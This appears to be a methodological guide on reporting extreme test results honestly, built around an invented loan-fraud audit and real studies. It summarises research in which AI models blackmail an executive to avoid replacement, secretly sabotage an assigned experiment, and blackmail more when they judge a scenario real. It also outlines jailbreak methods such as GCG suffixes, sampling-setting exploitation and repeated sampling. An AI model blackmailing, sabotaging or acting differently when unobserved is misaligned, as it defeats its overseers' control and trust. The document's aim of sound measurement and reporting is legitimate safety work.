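Jones and colleagues' forecasts can help a tester decide whether to spend a limited budget on a cheap model that writes many test prompts or an expensive one that writes fewer but better prompts. Choosing by forecast identified the more productive model in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that was better in most settings. When the probabilities of harm reached by the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

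In the loan audit, lying could win up to 90 further approvals among the applications that the auditor tested, and a simple overstatement of income produced 50 of them. She can sort all 90 by what the applicant would need:

| What the applicant has (invented audit) | Wrong approvals gained by lying |
|---|---|
| One simple lie and no knowledge of the model | 50 |
| A broker who has tried 20 different lies | 70 |
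| A copy of the model | 90 |

Keeping the model secret would protect against the last 20 but not the first 50, and that protection would last only until someone found a lie that works and shared it. The auditor should therefore record the effort needed to find each lie separately from the effort needed to reuse it, since reuse may take no longer than filling in a form.

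## Reporting an extreme result so that it is not misread

The loan auditor has found 620 failures in the broad set, 240 in the feasible set, 90 loans that applicants could get by lying, and 70 wrong decisions after random slips. Most people who hear about the audit will remember at most one number. If she gives them a maximum, many will probably mistake it for a typical result, even if she labels it correctly.

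### What readers make of "up to"

The best evidence comes from advertising. *Effects of a Bristol Windows Advertisement with an "Up To" Savings Claim* (Hastak and Murphy, 2012), a study commissioned by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), describes interviews with 360 homeowners in five American shopping malls. Each person saw one of three versions of an advertisement for replacement windows, assigned at random. The first promised savings of "up to 47%" on heating and cooling bills, the second left out the words "up to", and the third kept them but added a box at the bottom stating that the average owner saves about 25%.

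| | "Up to 47%" | "47%" | "Up to 47%" with the average in a box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought the ad implied that half or more of users would save about 47% | 48.2% | 40.9% | 46.1% |
| Personally believed that all or almost all users would | 26.3% | 23.5% | 13.0% |
| Average saving that respondents expected | 37.1% | 38.2% | 36.2% |

Nearly half (48.2%) of the people who read "up to 47%" thought at least half of buyers would save 47%. The true share of misreaders may be higher, because the 48.2% is a share of all readers, including those who hadn't noticed the figure. Among those who recalled it, at least two-thirds misread it.

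The box halved the share of people who believed that practically everyone would save 47%, but it barely changed the average expectation. Only 26.1% of the people who saw the ad with the box could recall what the box said. Of those who could, 43% still thought the ad promised that at least half of users would save about 47%.

With about 115 people per version, the study could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points, so it doesn't prove that qualifiers are useless. People who read audits may also be more careful than shoppers. But the study is a good reason not to rely on a two-word qualifier or a box at the bottom of the page.

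In the FTC's view, advertisers who claim "up to" a figure should be able to show that consumers are likely to get that maximum in normal circumstances. An auditor can't meet that standard with an extreme result, because she searched for abnormal circumstances to produce it.

### A 96% blackmail rate

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (June 2025) describes an experiment in which 16 language models handled email for a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. They also implied that colleagues had already failed to change his mind and that nobody could overrule him in time. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96 of 100 runs.

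Fortune and VentureBeat both put the experiment's maximum blackmail rate, 96%, in their headlines. The Fortune article, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025), quotes Anthropic's warning that the researchers had forced the models to choose between failure and harm. But it also gives DeepSeek-R1's 79% as the lowest rate, when 79% was the median. Seven of the 16 models had lower rates, including GPT-4o with 15% and Llama 4 Maverick with about 0%.

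Anthropic's report made this mistake easy to make. Its opening chart shows five models, all with rates of 79% or more, and the chart with all 16 comes much later. The researchers had also revised the prompt repeatedly to make two Claude models misbehave more often, so the 96% rate applies to one tuned situation. When they removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone. Anthropic mentioned near the top that it had seen no such behaviour in real use, but put most of the other limitations at the end.

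However, an artificial test doesn't necessarily exaggerate the problem. In a variant of the experiment, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was being tested. A more convincing scenario might therefore have produced more blackmail. Anthropic cautions that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour, so a report should say that it is unknown whether the test overstates or understates the problem.

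In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) complain that the media pick up research of this kind "often in lurid terms". They ask researchers to use control conditions, rely less on anecdotes and avoid describing models as if they had human motives. Anthropic did run a control. A headline that gave the rate as 0% without a threat or conflict and up to 96% with both would have been much harder to misread.

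*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a follow-up by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), is more careful. In one of its scenarios, an AI agent objects to an experiment its employer has told it to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 34% to 74% for the true rate in that scenario. Lynch and colleagues put Wilson intervals on their charts and note that the intervals don't account for mistakes by the model that graded the runs. They also warn that they were searching for failures, and that the chart is "not a broad model ranking".

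### A precedent from banking

US law requires the Federal Reserve to test large banks every year against a hypothetical recession. In the severe scenario of its *2026 Stress Test Scenarios*, unemployment rises from 4.5% to 10%, house prices fall by 30%, and share prices fall by about 58%. In the document's baseline scenario, unemployment briefly reaches 4.6% and then drifts down to 4.2%. Both scenarios use the same 28 variables, and the document states several times that neither is a Federal Reserve forecast.

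The Federal Reserve (2026) put this warning in the main text of its February press release announcing the scenarios, directly before the paragraph with the 10% unemployment figure. A journalist reading the release would see the warning before the figure.

An AI auditor can copy both habits by reporting the extreme condition beside an ordinary one, using the same measures for each, and by putting the warning next to the number. The comparison is limited, though, because the Federal Reserve chooses one severe recession for all the banks and doesn't search for the one that would hurt each bank most. A bank that survives the chosen recession could still fail in a milder downturn that happened to hit its particular borrowers.

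### Name the quantity before comparing rates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that before testers compare two attack success rates, they should define the estimand, the exact quantity that a reported number is meant to estimate. Otherwise, the comparison may be like one between two-year survival on a new drug and three-year survival on an old one.

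Their main example is a comparison by Huang and colleagues of two ways to jailbreak Llama 2 13B Chat. GCG adds a string of characters to a harmful request and refines the string over 500 steps. Generation Exploitation, which Huang and colleagues developed, leaves the request alone and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 0.31 for GCG and 0.89 for Generation Exploitation, and concluded that their own method was more effective.

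The two numbers measure different things. For GCG, the researchers took one answer to each request. For Generation Exploitation, they generated 392 answers to each request, eight under each of 49 settings, and scored the one that looked most harmful. Even if each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful about 98% of the time. If that chance were the same for every request, about 0.6% per answer would be enough to produce the reported 0.89.

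Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the Generation Exploitation experiment on two Llama 2 models and also counted single answers. About 20% of single answers were harmful at every setting except those with the most randomness. That is less than GCG's 31%, so the ranking might reverse if both methods got one attempt, but nobody reran GCG to check. More randomness mattered mainly because it gave many requests a small chance of success where they had almost none before, and repeated sampling makes at least one success more likely.

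Chouldechova and colleagues also tested whether complicated jailbreaks do better than simply asking again. Chu and colleagues had compared 17 jailbreak methods, with about 50 attempts each, and the best one reached a success rate of 0.88 on Llama 2 7B Chat. Their baseline, the plain request with one answer, reached 0.31. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each plain request 50 times, the success rate was 0.83. The judges differed, so 0.83 and 0.88 aren't strictly comparable, but the jailbreak's advantage over the baseline came mostly from the number of attempts. The 0.83 isn't comparable to Huang and colleagues' 0.89 either, because it comes from a different model and different requests.

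Some of those requests weren't harmful in the first place, so a high success rate on the list is weak evidence about a model's safety. One request was for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten requests on political activities would clearly break OpenAI's rules if the model complied.

The loan auditor could easily make a similar mistake by comparing the fraud search result with the 7% failure rate for ordinary slips. The search found that 110 of the 300 applications that deserved rejection (37%) could get approved, while the 7% covers all 1,000 applications and also counts wrong rejections. If 24 of the same 300 applications got approved after a random slip, the comparable typical rate would be 8%, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 12%.

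### When the judge makes mistakes

Testers of language models usually let another model decide which answers are harmful. Let α be the true share of harmful answers, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected reported rate is

$$\mathrm{TPR}\times\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\times(1-\alpha).$$

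Suppose the judge catches 90% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

| True rate | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (ordinary use) | 1.8% | 4.9% | 6.7% |
| 62% (under attack) | 55.8% | 1.9% | 57.7% |

The judge's errors more than triple the typical rate and slightly lower the extreme one, so true rates that differ by a factor of 31 are reported as differing by a factor of less than nine. At the typical rate, almost three-quarters of the flagged answers are harmless.

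If the auditor knows the judge's error rates, she can work backwards:

$$\alpha=\frac{\text{reported rate}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

This correction works much better for the extreme rate than for the typical rate. If she is unsure whether the judge wrongly flags 4% or 6% of harmless answers, the corrected extreme rate lies between 61.5% and 62.4%, while the corrected typical rate could be anything from 0.8% to 3.1%. She should therefore spend most of her checking time on the ordinary answers, and have people grade some that the judge passed as well as some that it flagged.

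A judge can also make two equally safe models look different. In one example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half of each model's answers are harmful and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet it labels 60% of one model's answers harmful and 46% of the other's. This happens if it catches 90% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of its safe ones, but catches 76% and wrongly flags 16% for the second model. Testers have found that two real judges often labeled a particular kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 as harmful, which rarely happened with other models.

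Attacks can also change the judge's error rates, for example when a string of random characters makes a model ramble in a way that looks like compliance, so an auditor should measure those rates separately for each model and each kind of test. The formula applies only when a tester counts one answer per request.

The loan auditor doesn't need a judge model, because the lender's system either approves an application or doesn't. But she relies on a list of correct decisions, and a mistake in that list has the same effect as a mistake by a judge model.

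### A reporting form

A short form can hold everything a reader needs to interpret an extreme result. The form below covers the fraud search in the invented audit. It assumes that applicants can misstate only three fields, which have 2,400 possible combinations of values.

| Item | Entry (invented audit) |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To find out whether applicants who should be rejected could get a loan by lying on the form |
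| Cases and failures counted | 300 past applications that deserved rejection; a failure is an approval |
| Perturbation set | Any believable answers about income, type of employment and housing; everything else stays as filed |
| Access | The auditor had a copy of the model; applicants normally have only the form |
| Budget | Up to 1 million runs of the model |
| Attempts | All 2,400 combinations for each application, 720,000 runs in total |
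| Result | 110 of 300 approved: 20 as filed and 90 more through lies |
| Evidence of search strength | The search covered every combination and found all three weaknesses that the auditor had planted in a copy of the model |
| Direction of the bound | Exact for these applications and these three fields; a lower bound if applicants can falsify anything else |
| Typical rate | 24 of 300 approved after one random slip: 8% (95% interval 5% to 12%) |
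| Claims not supported | How many applicants lie, how many liars succeed, and whether forged documents would work |

The auditor tried only some of the changes in the feasible set, so the entry for its bound would read "at least 240 of 1,000, and at most 750". Evidence of how strong the search was then matters much more. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence against planted documents that cut an attack's success rate to 1%, but an attacker who adapted to the defence succeeded 62% of the time.

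The extreme result also needs an interval if the lender wants to apply it to future customers. If the 300 applications are a random sample, the share of similar applicants who could get approved is between about 31% and 42%.

The last line of the form lists what the lender still has to find out before it can estimate its losses. Suppose it receives 10,000 applications a year in the same proportions, so that the model would correctly reject 2,800 of them as filed. If 5% of those applicants (140 people) overstate their income by 20%, about 25 of them would get a loan, because in the audit this lie worked for 50 of 280 applicants. The lender has to get the 5% figure from another source, such as a check of payslips, and the estimate also assumes that liars resemble other applicants.

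### Rewriting a headline and a summary

Here is a misleading report of the invented audit:

> **Loan model fails 62% of the time**
>
> An independent audit has found that the lender's model makes the wrong decision in up to 62% of cases. Applicants can trick it with small changes to their forms.

The 62% comes from the broad set and is irrelevant to fraud. The words "up to" are accurate, but the window study suggests that many readers would ignore them. The second sentence also leaves out how many applicants could trick the model and how they would do it.

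A better version begins with the question that the lender asked:

> **Lying could win loans for 90 of 280 applicants the model rightly rejects**
>
> The auditor took 280 applications that the model had correctly rejected and tried every believable answer about income, employment and housing. False answers won approval for 90 of them. For 50 of those 90, adding 20% to the applicant's income was enough. The audit did not measure how many people lie. In a separate test of everyday mistakes, such as a mistyped postcode, the model got 7% of all applications wrong, compared with 5% without the mistakes. The lender should check income and employment against payslips before it pays out.

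This headline still leads with an extreme result, because fraud was the purpose of the test. It is safer than the first version because "could" and "lying" are part of the claim, so they are harder for a reader to drop than "up to". The number's denominator is also stated. The typical rate is in the summary rather than a footnote, and is clearly labeled as coming from a different test on different applications. The 62% belongs in an appendix, next to an explanation of the broad set.

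### Charts of failure against severity

One extreme rate hides how the model behaves on the way there. Anthropic's experiment can illustrate this, because the researchers tested the same models under increasing pressure:

| Blackmail rate | Neither threat nor conflict | Threat of replacement | Threat and conflicting goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 66% | 79% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 0% | 51% | 80% |
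| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 25% | 79% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | about 0% | 80% |

The four models look the same in a chart that shows only the last column. The middle column shows that a threat of replacement was enough to make DeepSeek-R1 blackmail in most runs, while GPT-4.1 hardly ever did so without a conflicting goal. This difference would matter to a company that never gives its models such a goal.

These conditions differ in kind, so bars suit them better than a line, which would suggest a measured scale. A line works well for the loan audit. The horizontal axis can show how far applicants may overstate their income, and the vertical axis can show the share of the 300 applications approved. The auditor should start both axes at zero, shade the range of overstatements that the lender has found in real applications, and add a second line for random changes of the same size. She should also include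 every model she tested, or explain on the chart why she left some out.

Severity can also mean how much harm a failure does, which needs a separate scale. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how the data company Scale AI scores this separately from the failure rate. Scale AI's graders score what the user asked for and how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm. A working program that scans for security holes is a medium finding if the user wanted to check their own code, and a critical one if they had named a target. A chart that only counted violations would count the two equally.

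### Wording for a passed test

The Federal Reserve's 2026 stress test results show how a headline can be broader than the result it reports. The Federal Reserve (2026) was precise in the text of its June press release, writing that all 32 banks stayed above their minimum capital requirements "during this year's hypothetical recession scenario", despite more than $708 billion in losses. But its headline said the test confirmed that large banks are well positioned to weather "a severe recession". The test covered only one severe recession, and another might affect the banks differently.

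Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, but adds that Anthropic's methods can't yet rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own. It also reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on made-up situations similar to the test, but misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. A report of a passed test should therefore state whether the developer trained the model on anything similar to the test.

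The report should also give the number of runs. In Lynch and colleagues' sabotage scenario, 10 of the 12 models never secretly sabotaged the experiment. But each model had only 20 runs, so any of these 10 could still do it about 14% of the time.

Suppose the loan company starts checking payslips, and the auditor repeats the fraud search and finds no successful lie. She could write, "With payslip checks in place, no false answer about income, employment or housing won a loan for any of the 280 applicants. The auditor did not test forged payslips." Writing "The model is secure against fraud" would greatly overstate the result. For similar future applicants, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1.1% on the share who could succeed. If she had tried only some of the combinations of false answers, she would have to write that she found no successful lie and give the number she tried.

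### Whether caveats bury a serious weakness

Some security researchers will object that all this caution helps companies ignore bad news, because a headline about 62% gets a response and a form with 11 entries does not.

Research on press coverage gives little support to the first half of this objection. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) analysed 996 press releases and found no evidence that caveats reduced coverage. When a press release contained a caveat, the odds that news stories would include one were more than nine times as high. An earlier study, *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, found news coverage for 59% of press releases with exaggerated advice and 52% of those without. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the study couldn't rule out an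 advantage of up to about 20 percentage points for exaggerated releases.

Both studies observed only what press offices chose to write. *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial with 312 press releases from nine British press offices. Shortly before publication, the researchers suggested more accurate headlines and claims for some releases, explicit statements about what the evidence could prove for others, and both or neither for the rest. News outlets covered 55% of releases with or without the suggestions about headlines and claims, 53% of those with the suggested statements, and 56% of those without them.

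The trial was a weak test, because press offices could reject the suggestions and many of the unaltered releases were already cautious. It also dealt with health research, and journalists may treat a security hole differently. But the available evidence suggests that accurate press releases lose little attention, and that an auditor can't count on journalists to repeat her caveats. Even when a press release in the trial contained a statement about cause and effect, only 20% of the resulting news stories included one. This is another reason to put the limits in the headline.

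The objection is right that a company can misuse a list of limitations, for example by citing the 8% approval rate for random slips in response to a report of successful fraud. The auditor can make this harder by stating whether each limitation means the problem could be more or less serious than reported. For example, "Applicants may also be able to falsify other fields" means that the problem could be more serious, so it should not be read as reassurance.

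An auditor can warn of a failure without giving a percentage. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt tests that serve only to prove that a failure exists, because one confirmed example is enough for that. If she discovers that adding 20% to the income on an application gets unsuitable applicants a loan, she should call the lender the same day with the altered application at hand. The report with the intervals can follow when the audit is finished.
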